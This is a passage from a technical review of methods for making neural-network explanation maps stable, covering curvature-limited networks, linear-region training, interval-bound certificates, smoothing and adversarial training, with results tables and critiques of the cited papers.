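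However, the theorem can't be true in this form. A counterexample is the network f(x) = s(x) + s(−x), which has one input and two neurons, where s is Softplus. At x = 0, the two slopes cancel and the gradient is zero, but the second derivatives add up to β/2. The normalised curvature is therefore infinite, or extremely large if the denominator contains a small constant, whereas the theorem gives a limit of about 2.8β. The proof goes wrong where it replaces a sum over neurons with the gradient of the whole network, because the neurons' contributions can cancel in the gradient without cancelling in the Hessian. The lemma holds for a one-dimensional chain because there is only one path from input to output, so nothing can cancel.

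The same problem arises in any smooth network whose output has a peak or a valley, because the gradient is zero there. The theorem can still suggest which quantities to reduce, but it doesn't guarantee a low normalised curvature.

A layerwise bound does work for the curvature itself, without division by the gradient. Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, consider a function g followed by a function f, and prove that

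curvature of the pair ≤ (curvature of g × slope of f) + (curvature of f × slope of g × slope of g),

where each slope and curvature is the largest over all inputs. Applying the rule repeatedly covers a network of any depth. For s(x) + s(−x), it gives a limit of 0.71β, and the true maximum is 0.5β. But a network can satisfy an absolute limit of this kind merely by shrinking its scores.

### Centred Softplus

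The normalised curvature of Softplus never exceeds β, so a small β limits an activation layer's contribution everywhere. However, a small β also increases the upward drift of stacked Softplus layers mentioned earlier. An input of zero becomes log(n + 1)/β after n layers, because zero is log(1)/β and each layer turns log(k)/β into log(k + 1)/β. Over the 17 activation layers of a ResNet-18, the drift is 2.9 at β = 1 and 29 at β = 0.1.

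Even a single layer has this problem. When β is small,

s(x) ≈ log 2/β + x/2 + βx²/8,

and the first term grows without limit as β approaches zero. Centred Softplus subtracts that term:

s₀(x) = log(1 + exp(βx))/β − log 2/β.

Centred Softplus, s₀(x), outputs zero at zero, so a stack of any depth also leaves zero unchanged. Centring only subtracts a constant, which changes neither the slope nor the curvature. The function approaches the straight line x/2 as β approaches zero, and ReLU as β grows. For x = 1 and β = 0.1, plain Softplus returns 7.44 and centred Softplus returns 0.51.

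An LCNN learns a separate β for each activation layer. With plain Softplus, every change to β during training would shift the layer's output, and the rest of the network would have to compensate. Centring removes this shift. If β were fixed, the network could instead learn biases that cancel the offset.

The β = 1 version of centred Softplus predates Srinivas and colleagues, who present the function as new. *SchNet* (2017), which describes a network for modelling molecules and materials, uses the same function, written as ln(0.5eˣ + 0.5). It gives the same reason for the shift, which is to make the output zero when the input is zero, and reports that the network converges better with it. In 2022, Srinivas and colleagues made β trainable and penalised it, which was new.

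### Limiting the slopes between the bends

Larger weights before the activation function can cancel the effect of a small β, so Srinivas and colleagues also limit the slopes of the linear layers.

For convolutions and fully connected layers, they use spectral normalisation, which divides the weights by the largest factor by which the layer can stretch an input. A convolution's full matrix would be very large, so they estimate this factor without building it. They apply the convolution and its transpose in turn to an array of numbers, rescaling it each time, until the estimate settles. After the division, a change to the layer's input can't produce a larger change in its output.

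Batch normalisation is harder to limit. It subtracts each channel's average and divides by the channel's standard deviation. During training, it calculates both from the current batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored running values, so it becomes a linear layer in which each channel's slope is 1 divided by its standard deviation, and the channel that varies least has the steepest slope.

Srinivas and colleagues first fixed the steepest slope at 1, but those networks often diverged or failed to train. They concluded that a network needs some of the scaling that batch normalisation provides. This may be partly because centred Softplus with a small β halves its input, and many such layers in a row would leave almost no signal. Their solution was to let the steepest slope S rise as far as a cap γ:

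output = min(γ, S) × BN(x)/S,

where BN(x) is the ordinary result. Suppose three channels have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 2, which give slopes of 10, 2 and 0.5. With γ = 4, the slopes become 4, 0.8 and 0.2. (The paper also describes the cap as a lower limit on the standard deviation. That would change only the first channel, but the code in the appendix rescales all three.) Each batch normalisation layer has its own γ, which training also adjusts.

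### The penalty

The training loss is

L = ℓ + λ_β Σᵢ βᵢ + λ_γ Σⱼ log γⱼ,

where ℓ is the ordinary loss, the first sum runs over the activation layers and the second over the batch normalisation layers. If every β were zero, every activation function would be x/2 and the class scores would be linear in the image.

This penalty is much simpler than the bound in the theorem. It omits the layer widths and adds the two kinds of term instead of multiplying them, because a product of slopes grows exponentially with depth. With 17 caps of 2, the product is 131,072, while the sum of their logarithms is 11.8. The penalty also leaves out the shortcuts in a ResNet, which add a block's input to its output. Even if the layers inside a block can't enlarge a change in the input, this addition can double it.

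The penalty involves only a few dozen numbers and no gradients with respect to the image, so training needs only its usual backward pass.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Srinivas and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes through the data. They measured the gradient, the Hessian and the normalised curvature of the loss on test images, and averaged the results over two training runs. The times are for one pass on an NVIDIA GTX 1080 Ti.

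| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature | Accuracy | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 270.9 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| Plain Softplus with weight decay | 18.1 | 1,053 | 70.4 | 77.4% | about 100 |
| LCNN | 22.0 | 1,144 | 69.5 | 77.3% | about 160 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 89.5 | 77.2% | about 270 |
| LCNN with gradient-norm penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 25.3 | 77.3% | about 350 |
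| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 116.3 | 76.5% | about 500 |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 63.8 | 77.0% | about 500 |

The LCNN reduced normalised curvature by almost three quarters, while its gradient norms stayed about the same. Adding the gradient-norm penalty, which shrinks the slope of the loss at the training images, reduced normalised curvature to 25.3, less than a tenth of the original value.

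The two penalties work well together because they act on different parts of the loss Hessian. The limits on β and γ reduce the part that comes from the curvature of the class scores, and the gradient-norm penalty reduces the softmax term. Srinivas and colleagues give much the same explanation, but they also claim in their appendix that the curvature of the loss is always below that of the class scores. A linear classifier is a counterexample, because its loss has curvature even though its scores have none.

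The networks trained with LCNN and gradient-norm penalties lost almost no accuracy, which is unsurprising because Srinivas and colleagues chose the strongest penalties that did not affect predictive performance. The results show how much curvature a ResNet-18 can lose while staying almost as accurate, but not how fast accuracy falls beyond that point. The adversarial training was also mild, with perturbations of length 0.1, so stronger versions could reduce accuracy more.

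### Plain Softplus did as well

The most important comparison in the table is between the LCNN and the plain Softplus network, whose normalised curvatures are practically the same, at 69.5 and 70.4. The Softplus network was no less accurate, and it trained as fast as the ordinary network, while the LCNN took 60% longer. All the networks used the same moderate weight decay, so the improvement over ordinary training presumably came from Softplus.

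Srinivas and colleagues also trained networks with only one of their three changes to the layers.

| Change | Normalised curvature | Hessian norm | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral normalisation of convolutions only | 358.9 | 8,381 | 77.6% |
| Capped batch normalisation only | 65.8 | 1,087 | 77.3% |
| Centred Softplus only | 57.5 | 734 | 77.3% |
| All three (LCNN) | 69.5 | 1,144 | 77.3% |

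Centred Softplus and capped batch normalisation, each used alone, gave slightly lower curvature than the full method. Spectral normalisation alone didn't help, although it accounts for most of the extra training time. It failed because ordinary batch normalisation undoes its scaling. If a convolution's output shrinks tenfold, so does its standard deviation, and dividing by that standard deviation restores the original scale.

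Srinivas and colleagues still recommend limiting every component, because one layer can compensate for the limits on another, as batch normalisation apparently did for the convolutions. In their ResNet-18, nothing compensated for the limit on β or the cap on batch normalisation, but this could happen in other architectures.

Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues give a shorter recipe on the page accompanying their code, which they found to work on image datasets. It uses centred Softplus, strong weight decay on β and the gradient-norm penalty, and omits spectral normalisation and the batch normalisation cap. They warn that their theory does not support this recipe and that it may fail for unusual architectures or types of data.

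None of the published tables reports results for plain Softplus with the gradient-norm penalty. The best result, 25.3, could therefore depend on the LCNN's special layers, or the penalty might work just as well with any sufficiently smooth activation function. The second explanation seems more likely because plain Softplus closely matched the LCNN without the penalty.

The method also lowered curvature for three other combinations of network and dataset. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and VGG-11 is an older CNN without shortcuts. Each cell lists normalised curvature, then accuracy.

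| Training | VGG-11, SVHN | ResNet-18, SVHN | VGG-11, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.2 / 96.0% | 78.2 / 96.4% | 85.8 / 73.3% |
| LCNN | 30.1 / 95.6% | 25.4 / 96.4% | 41.1 / 73.8% |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 33.3 / 96.0% | 39.6 / 96.6% | 48.3 / 72.7% |
| LCNN with gradient-norm penalty | 17.1 / 96.2% | 15.3 / 96.5% | 24.5 / 73.0% |
| Adversarial training | 24.2 / 96.4% | 24.5 / 96.6% | 27.4 / 71.1% |

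The combination again gave the lowest curvature, but the reduction was three- to fivefold, compared with more than tenfold for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training gave lower curvature than the LCNN alone in every case. These tests did not include plain Softplus.

### Stability of the gradient

To test whether low curvature made the maps more stable, Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images and plotted the relative gradient change against the magnitude of the noise. The change grew with the noise much as the theory predicts. The gradient of the LCNN trained with the added gradient-norm penalty changed about a tenth as much as the ordinary network's.

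For a step of 0.01 on CIFAR-100, the approximate limit on the relative change (step length times normalised curvature) is about 2.7 for the ordinary network and 0.25 for the LCNN with the gradient-norm penalty. The ratio agrees with the measured improvement.

However, these two values use the average curvature over the test images. A true limit for one image must use the highest curvature within 0.01 of that image and include the exponential factor that allows for a growing gradient. Even if the curvature never rose above its average, including this factor would give limits of about 41 and 0.33.

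The noise was also extremely faint. The strongest noise in the test had length 0.1. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that changes a typical value in a CIFAR image by about half a level on the usual scale of 0 to 255, so saving the image with whole-number pixel values would erase much of the noise. The strongest noise that Dombrowski and colleagues used in their main tests was about 14 times as long. At that length, the approximate limit is 35 even for the best LCNN, so the theory doesn't rule out a completely different map.

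The results from Srinivas and colleagues are good evidence that the maps are stable under very faint random noise. But the researchers did not search for perturbations that would disturb the maps, so the results don't show how stable the maps would be under a deliberate attack.

When the predictions were attacked with perturbations of length 0.1, accuracy was 37.6% for the ordinary network, 38.0% with plain Softplus and 39.7% for the LCNN. It was 61.1% with the gradient-norm penalty alone, 63.4% with the LCNN and the penalty combined, and 64.7% after adversarial training. A stronger attack gave much the same ranking. Reducing curvature greatly reduced how fast the gradient changes relative to its length, but it did little to protect the predictions unless the gradient was also made smaller.

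### The gap between training and test images

Gradient and Hessian norms were much larger on test images with all four kinds of training for which Srinivas and colleagues report the relative difference.

| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Normalised curvature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.75 | 12.28 | 0.025 |
| Gradient-norm penalty | 11.33 | 11.22 | 0.017 |
| LCNN | 19.99 | 11.33 | 0.129 |
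| LCNN with gradient-norm penalty | 21.82 | 10.43 | 0.146 |

The printed formula for these values, |test − train| / test, can't be right, because it can never exceed 1 when the test value is larger. Dividing by the training value instead would fit both the table and the statement that the test norms are more than ten times as large. The ordinary network's average gradient would then be 12.75 times as long on test images as on training images.

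Despite this large gap, the gradient-norm penalty apparently worked on new images too, cutting the average gradient by slightly more than half on both training and test images. On test images, the average fell from 19.7 to 8.9. The test averages in the earlier table and the ratios here imply that it fell from about 1.5 to 0.7 on training images.

Srinivas and colleagues leave the cause of the gap to future work, though the network's near-certainty on its training images, discussed earlier, would explain it. They suggest that normalised curvature may be a stable property of a network. The two averages differ by only 2.5% for the ordinary network and by 13% to 15% for the LCNNs. The LCNNs' difference is still small, but it is surprising that it is larger, since the limits on β and γ are the same for every image.

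### Later work

In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues tested plain Softplus but not the LCNN. In their worst-case tests of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, using Softplus from the start of training lowered the average score from 0.61 to 0.10. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% for the ordinary network, a difference well within the variation they report. These results support plain Softplus on larger images and against a deliberate attack, the two conditions that the 2022 study did not test.

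Making the activation function as smooth as possible may not suit adversarial training. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) trained networks adversarially with three families of smooth activation functions, varying the sharpness of each. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, predictions withstood attacks best when the function's largest second derivative was between 4 and 10. For Softplus, this derivative is β/4, so the range corresponds to a β between 16 and 40. They attribute the lower robustness below the range to too little flexibility, and above it to a more sharply curved training loss. They trained each network only once and did not examine explanation maps. Even so, their results are a reason to check that β does not fall too far when adversarial training is combined with a penalty on β.

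Entesari and colleagues used their layerwise curvature bound as a training penalty to help prove that no perturbation up to a given length can change a prediction. For a CIFAR-10 network with six convolutional and two fully connected layers, they could prove this for 49.5% of test images at a length of 0.14. The network's accuracy was 61.2%, compared with 80.0% for ordinary training. Accuracy did not fall in a fully connected network, but it was only about 62% with ordinary training. A proven limit on curvature can therefore reduce a convolutional network's accuracy far more than the looser penalties of the 2022 study, which reduced measured curvature but guaranteed nothing about any particular image.

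## Training for provable stability

Two training methods give guarantees for individual explanation maps that are tight enough to use, at least for small networks, whereas the weight-norm bound of Dombrowski and colleagues is very loose. The first method keeps ReLU and moves the kinks away from the training images. The second calculates a range for each pixel's derivative and trains the network to narrow these ranges. Both guarantees cover every perturbation up to a stated size.

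### The distance to the nearest kink

A ReLU network's Gradient explanation of a class score stays constant until the image leaves its linear region. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019), in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, calculate how far the image is from the region's boundary.

Let z be a neuron's pre-activation, which is the weighted sum that enters its ReLU, and let ∇z be the gradient of z with respect to the pixels. The neuron switches on or off where z = 0. A step δ inside the region changes z by ∇z·δ, which is at most ‖∇z‖ × ‖δ‖. Bringing z to zero therefore takes a step of length |z|/‖∇z‖ or more. The distance from the image to the boundary is the smallest of these ratios over all the neurons:

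distance = min |z| / ‖∇z‖.

The table gives an example with three neurons.

| Neuron | Size of the pre-activation | Norm of its gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.3 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 4.0 | 0.15 |

If the network has no other neurons, a step must be at least 0.15 long to change the map. Neuron C has the largest pre-activation but still sets this limit, because its pre-activation also changes fastest.

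The formula also works for neurons in deep layers. Their gradients depend on which earlier neurons are active, but no earlier neuron can switch on or off until the image has moved at least as far as the smallest ratio. Max-pooling adds more boundaries, so Lee and colleagues recommend replacing it with average-pooling or convolutions with larger strides.

In the two-unit ReLU network, both pre-activations have size 0.1 at the point (0.1, −0.1), and their gradients have length 1. The map therefore stays at (1, 0) for any step shorter than 0.1. In larger networks, neighbouring regions occasionally have the same gradient, so the map stays constant over a longer step than the formula guarantees.

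The guarantee covers only the Gradient explanation of a class score. Gradient×Input still changes inside the region because the pixel values change, and Integrated Gradients depends on all the regions between the baseline and the image. The gradient of a log-probability can also change because softmax is non-linear.

### Training for larger regions

The most direct objective subtracts the distance from the ordinary loss ℓ:

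L = ℓ(x) − λ min |z| / ‖∇z‖.

This is difficult to optimise because only the nearest neuron affects the penalty for each image, and the ratio can grow without limit as ‖∇z‖ approaches zero.

Lee and colleagues make the problem easier by using the fact that a neuron's scale is arbitrary. Multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 changes neither the network's output nor the ratio |z|/‖∇z‖. Training can therefore ask for every |z| to be at least 1. The distance is then at least 1/‖∇z‖ for every neuron, so shrinking the gradients enlarges the region. This leads to an objective they call ROLL, for robust local linearity:

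L = ℓ(x) + (λ/N) Σ [‖∇z‖² + C max(0, 1 − |z|)],

where the sum runs over all N neurons. The second term in the brackets penalises pre-activations that are too close to zero. It also stops the network from lowering the first term merely by shrinking its weights. The price of the easier objective is that it rewards an improvement in the average neuron, whereas the nearest neuron alone determines the size of the region. They also tried applying the penalty only to the neurons with the highest values, but the results were then more sensitive to λ and C.

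Computing ∇z for every neuron would take one backward pass per neuron. ROLL avoids this by fixing each ReLU as on or off according to its state at the image, which makes the network linear. Each neuron's derivative with respect to pixel k is then the neuron's value for an image with a 1 at pixel k and zeros elsewhere, minus its value for an all-zero image. For large images, training does this for a random sample of pixels and scales up the sum of squared derivatives, which gives the right value on average.

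On MNIST, one training step took 1.3 milliseconds without the penalty and 312 milliseconds with the penalty computed by backward passes. The method based on forward passes reduced this to 27 milliseconds, and sampling three of the 784 pixels reduced it further to 3 milliseconds. Accuracy and region sizes were comparable with and without sampling.

### How large the regions become

Lee and colleagues trained fully connected networks with four hidden layers of 300 neurons on MNIST. The distances below are for test images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

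| Training | Accuracy | Distance, 25th percentile | Median distance | Largest distance | Distinct regions among 10,000 test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 0.0003 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 | 10,000 |
| ROLL, C = 0.25 | 98% | 0.0037 | 0.0092 | 0.107 | 9,986 |
| ROLL, C = 1 | 97% | 0.0125 | 0.0297 | 0.435 | 8,523 |

The median distance grew about 15-fold with no visible loss of accuracy, and about 50-fold for a loss of one percentage point.

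However, even the enlarged regions are tiny. With whole-number pixel values from 0 to 255, the smallest possible change, one pixel by one level, has a length of 0.0039. For the median image, the ordinary network's guarantee doesn't cover even that change, while the first ROLL network's guarantee covers a change of one level in 5 of the 784 pixels and the second's in 57. The strongest noise in the main CIFAR-10 tests of Dombrowski and colleagues would have a length of about 0.7 on an MNIST image, more than 20 times the best median distance.

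Very large regions also have a drawback. In the 97% network, some regions contained visually similar digits from different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. The Gradient explanation of any class score is the same for all images in a region, so the map for "7" can't show what distinguishes the two digits.

To test the method on photographs, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-18 on Caltech-256, which has 256 object classes. At 299 by 299 pixels, each image has about 270,000 input values, so calculating the exact distances would have taken too much computation. They instead measured how much the gradient of the correct class's score changed when every value could move by up to 8/256. Such a perturbation can have a length of 16, so the test probably crosses many linear regions.

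ROLL lowered the median change under random perturbations from 777 to 732. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines the most damaging perturbations found so far, caused a median change of 1,118 in the ordinary network and 1,047 in the ROLL network. Accuracy was almost the same, at 80.7% and 80.8%. These improvements in stability, about 6%, are much smaller than those on MNIST and come with no guarantee. The scores measure absolute changes in the gradient, and ROLL penalises the gradients of the hidden neurons, so some of the improvement may come from a smaller gradient rather than a steadier map.

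### A related penalty for robust predictions

Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, use the same distance for a different purpose. They want to prove that a small perturbation can't change the predicted class. Their penalty is

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

where d_B is the distance to the boundary of the linear region and d_D estimates the distance to the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes. The constants γ_B and γ_D set the distances beyond which the penalty stops. For misclassified images, d_D is negative, which raises the penalty. They also adapt the calculation to a limit on how much each pixel can change. In that case, the ratio divides |z| by the sum of the absolute entries of ∇z instead of by its norm.

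In their experiments with a one-hidden-layer network, the decision boundary was closer than the edge of the linear region for 99.97% of traffic-sign images. For a CNN trained with the same penalty, this was true of none of the traffic signs or MNIST digits and only 0.09% of the Fashion-MNIST images. A perturbation can therefore usually leave the CNN's linear region without changing the prediction, and such a perturbation can alter a map unnoticed.

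Moving the kinks away also makes other kinds of proof easier. An exact solver with a limit of two minutes per image took almost 2,000 minutes to check 1,000 MNIST images on an ordinary CNN and certified only 1% of them. When the CNN was trained with the penalty, the solver took between 35 and 79 minutes and settled at least 99.3% of cases. It had fewer combinations to consider because fewer neurons might switch.

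### Calculating a range for every derivative

*Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022) allows the image to cross kinks but limits the resulting change in the gradient. It uses interval bound propagation, which computes a lower and an upper limit for each value in the network instead of a single number.

The forward pass starts with an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε for each pixel. For a weighted sum, the centre of the new interval is the weighted sum of the old centres plus the bias. Its half-width is the sum of the old half-widths, each multiplied by the absolute value of its weight. Applying ReLU to both ends gives the limits on the neuron's output.

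The backward pass uses the slope of each ReLU, which is 1 if the ReLU's whole input interval is positive and 0 if the whole interval is negative. If the interval includes zero, the slope could be either, and the method treats it as any number from 0 to 1. Multiplying these slope intervals by the weights, layer by layer, gives a lower limit lᵢ and an upper limit uᵢ for the derivative with respect to each pixel. These limits hold for every image in the starting box.

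The next table applies this to the two-unit network at (0.1, −0.1), showing the range for the first pixel's derivative.

| Activation | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | exactly 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Softplus, β = 5 | 0.56 to 0.68 | 0.38 to 0.82 |

With ReLU, the derivative has a single value until the box reaches a kink, and then its range immediately widens to the maximum. Softplus's derivative always has a range of possible values, but that range widens gradually as the box grows. Wicker and colleagues used ReLU for their own networks.

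Training adds the widths of the ranges to the ordinary loss:

L = ℓ(x) + α Σᵢ (uᵢ − lᵢ).

Calculating the limits takes about as much computation as four forward passes, whatever the number of pixels. The method can also use an interval for each weight, which bounds how much the map changes when the network's weights change slightly.

If the widths were all zero, the gradient would be constant throughout the box. On a two-dimensional toy problem, strengthening the constraint eventually produced a completely linear classifier.

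### Why the ranges can be too wide

The limits are always valid, but they are often wider than necessary because the calculation treats related quantities as independent. An extreme case is the network f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x, so its derivative is always 1. At any point except zero, exactly one of the two ReLUs is active. But if the input interval includes zero, the method lets each slope vary independently from 0 to 1 and calculates a derivative between 0 and 2. Training would penalise this network for a change in its derivative that can't happen.

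Linear layers also make the intervals too wide. Rotating a two-pixel image by 45 degrees increases the half-width of each interval from ε to about 1.4ε. A second rotation increases it to 2ε, although the two rotations together only swap the pixels and change one sign, so the true half-width is still ε. After ten such layers, the interval is 32 times its original width. Deep networks compound both kinds of error, because wider intervals leave more neurons that might switch.

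Linear relaxations replace each uncertain ReLU with a region bounded by straight lines. *Position* (2025), a critique of how researchers use certified robustness, notes that these relaxations usually give tighter bounds than intervals but are less general. Exact solvers are more precise still, but according to Wicker and colleagues they are infeasible for CNNs with over half a million parameters, a size that intervals can handle.

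### Results on six datasets

Wicker and colleagues ran their tests on two sets of financial records and four sets of 28-by-28-pixel images. The CNN had two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a fully connected layer of 100 neurons.

| Dataset | Content | Network | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | Census records | Fully connected, 2 layers of 256 neurons | None |
| German Credit | Credit records | Fully connected, 2 layers of 256 neurons | None |
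| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Fully connected, 2 layers, and CNN | About 2 points for each 0.01 of ε in training |
| PneumoniaMNIST | Chest X-rays | CNN | 3% |
| DermaMNIST | Colour photographs of skin conditions | CNN | 5% |
| BloodMNIST | Colour images of blood cells | CNN | 20% |

For the image datasets, they tried to prove that no perturbation could make the map resemble any of 20 targets, each a small square near a corner of the image. On the medical images, they trained with ε = 0.01 and tested with ε = 0.025, which is about 6 levels per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. Only their training method gave more than a trivial number of certificates.

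The share of certified test images rose from 0% to 73% on one medical dataset, which may be either DermaMNIST or BloodMNIST. The caption that gives this result appears to describe DermaMNIST, but it also gives a 20% loss of accuracy, which the appendix reports for BloodMNIST.

For the fully connected MNIST networks, the proof held even at ε = 1, which covers every possible image. This suggests that their gradients vary within narrow limits everywhere, perhaps because the networks are close to linear.

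On PneumoniaMNIST, the ordinary network also resisted most attacks on its map, yet the method could certify almost none of its images. A large gap usually indicates a loose bound, but a weak attack would also produce one. It is hard to tell which is responsible without a stronger attack or a tighter bound.

Other penalties can yield some certificates if the box is small enough, so training specifically for the certificate is not always essential. With ε halved to 0.0125 on MNIST, a gradient-norm penalty evaluated at randomly perturbed images came second, considerably behind interval training.

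### What the certificates leave open

A certificate is stronger when it allows less change, and the published thresholds are not very strict. For untargeted attacks, Wicker and colleagues find the map in the calculated range that differs most from the original, divide its length by the original map's length, and accept a ratio of up to 2. In the two-unit ReLU network with ε = 0.2, the original map is (1, 0) and the most different one is (0, 1). The ratio is 1, so the network passes even though the map has turned by 90 degrees.

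In the test against corner targets, an attack succeeds if the mean squared error between the map and the target is at most 0.04. The target is a 5 by 5 square of ones on a background of zeros, so a blank map has an error of 25/784, or 0.032. It would therefore count as a successful attack. The experiments presumably used a different scale from the one printed. If a blank map counts as far from the target on that scale, a network could be certified just because its gradient is very small. An appendix outlines a version based on cosine similarity, which ignores the map's magnitude, but the experiments don't use it.

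The two training methods also provide no guarantees for new images in advance. They enlarge the regions or narrow the ranges at the training images, but a user has to repeat the calculation for each new image to learn whether it has a useful guarantee.

### Guarantees for larger networks

The interval method does not handle pooling or batch normalisation, which rules out most standard CNNs. Wicker and colleagues also report that they could not scale it to architectures such as VGG-16 because the approximation errors became too large. They expect their method to improve as bounds for predictions improve, and research on those bounds is still active. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval propagation is central to all recent leading methods for training networks with provably robust predictions. The paper identifies the same source of looseness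 in the bounds, which is neurons that could be either on or off within the box.

Another approach leaves the network alone and certifies an average of its maps over many randomly perturbed copies of the image. Wang and Kong (2024), in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions*, draw the copies from a ball of radius r around the image. When the image moves slightly, the old and new balls overlap, so most of the average stays the same. If h is the averaged map, the cosine similarity between the old and new versions is at least

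‖h‖ / √(‖h‖² + M²R²),

where M is an upper limit on the length of any single map. R measures how little the balls overlap, from 0 if they coincide to 2 if they are separate.

The formula applies to any architecture and takes little computation once h is known, but its guarantee weakens as images get larger, because the overlap between two balls shrinks as the number of dimensions rises. If r is 100 times the length of the perturbation, the guaranteed similarity is at most about 0.92 for a CIFAR-10 image and 0.47 for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, since M can't be smaller than ‖h‖. A larger r improves the guarantee, but the average then includes images that look less like the original.

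*Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) also uses random noise after training, to certify the importance of individual pixels. In both cases, the certified map describes an average over noisy images, not what the network computes for the original image. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tests stability with random samples and adversarial searches, and doesn't attempt a numerical guarantee. It treats the maximum rate at which a deep network's gradient can change as intractable to compute exactly.

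## Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

Methods based on interval bounds and linear regions give guarantees only for small networks. Adversarial training gives no guarantees about explanation maps, but it works with almost any CNN, including the large ones that classify photographs. It aims to stop small perturbations from changing the prediction, and more stable maps are a side effect.

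### How adversarial training flattens the network

Instead of the loss at the training image, adversarial training minimises the worst loss nearby:

L = max ℓ(x + δ), where no pixel value changes by more than ε.

The limit ε is the attack budget. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly moves every pixel value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any value that has changed by more than ε. Training then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed image.

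For a small perturbation,

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + ∇ℓ·δ + ½ δᵀHδ,

where H is the Hessian of the loss. The slope term, ∇ℓ·δ, is largest when every pixel value changes by the full ε in the direction given by the sign of its derivative. It then equals ε times the sum of the absolute derivatives. The curvature term for the same perturbation is proportional to ε². Lowering the total makes the network less steep and, in the directions the attack uses, less curved. Halving the budget halves the slope term and quarters the curvature term, so a very small budget mainly reduces steepness.

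This flattening prompted Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues to design CURE. They used the same quadratic approximation to argue that very robust predictions require low curvature. In the CIFAR-100 comparison by Srinivas and colleagues, adversarial training cut normalised curvature by about three quarters.

### Why steady predictions can have unsteady gradients

The adversarial loss depends on the network's output at the perturbed image. It contains no term for the gradient there, so a network can satisfy it while its gradient still changes quickly. Take a score with two pixels,

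g = x1 + 0.01 sin(100 × x2),

whose gradient is (1, cos(100 × x2)). At x2 = 0 the gradient is (1, 1), and the two pixels are equally important. At x2 = 0.0157 it is (1, 0), and all the importance belongs to the first pixel. The map has turned by 45 degrees while the score has changed by only 0.01.

An attack with a budget of 0.1 can lower this score by 0.1 through the first pixel, but by at most 0.02 through the ripple. Removing the ripple during training therefore does little to improve robustness to the attack, although the ripple causes all of the instability. A penalty that compares gradients at nearby points, such as CURE, would penalise the ripple much more strongly, because its second derivative reaches 100.

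### Choosing the shape of the attack

*Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training* (Gong, Dou and Farnia, 2024) shows how the limit on the attack determines how training changes the gradient. The method starts from a gradient penalty that would give the map a desired structure, then derives the matching attack. The table gives three such pairs of penalty and attack, correct to first order.

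| Limit on the attack | Resulting penalty on the loss gradient |
|---|---|
| Each pixel value changes by at most ε | ε × sum of the absolute derivatives |
| The perturbation of each image patch has length at most ε | ε × sum of the gradient's lengths in the patches |
| Changes up to ε₁ are free, and larger ones incur a cost that grows quadratically | ε₁ × sum of the absolute derivatives + ε₂ × squared length of the gradient |

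The first penalty favours sparse maps, in which a few pixels have most of the importance. The second favours maps made of connected patches. The third is the elastic net, for which the best attack changes a pixel with derivative d by ε₁·sign(d) + 2ε₂d. Statisticians value the elastic net's squared term because it makes the choice of important variables less sensitive to small changes in the data.

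The analysis leaves out the curvature term, so it explains the structure of the maps better than their stability. The omitted term is at most λε²/2, where ε is here the length of the perturbation and λ bounds how fast the loss gradient can change.

Gong and colleagues tested the three attacks on ImageNette with an EfficientNet, a compact type of CNN. The Gini index measures sparsity, from 0 when all pixels are equally important to close to 1 when a single pixel has all the importance.

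| Training | Accuracy | Gini index |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.0% | 0.47 |
| Pixel limit, ε = 0.01 | 90.5% | 0.57 |
| Pixel limit, ε = 0.05 | 84.1% | 0.62 |
| Pixel limit, ε = 0.10 | 78.9% | 0.66 |
| Patch limit, ε = 0.50 | 87.6% | 0.49 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.01 | 87.7% | 0.57 |
| Elastic net, ε₁ = ε₂ = 0.05 | 84.7% | 0.62 |

When Gong and colleagues attacked the maps directly, those from the adversarially trained networks kept more of their top pixels than those from the ordinary network, even when the ordinary network's maps were averaged over noisy copies of the image. The patch and elastic-net versions were slightly steadier than the pixel version. Adding the same norms to the loss as penalties, instead of training adversarially, did not produce structured maps. Since the two approaches agree to first order, Gong and colleagues attribute the failure to the difficulty of optimising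 such a penalty.

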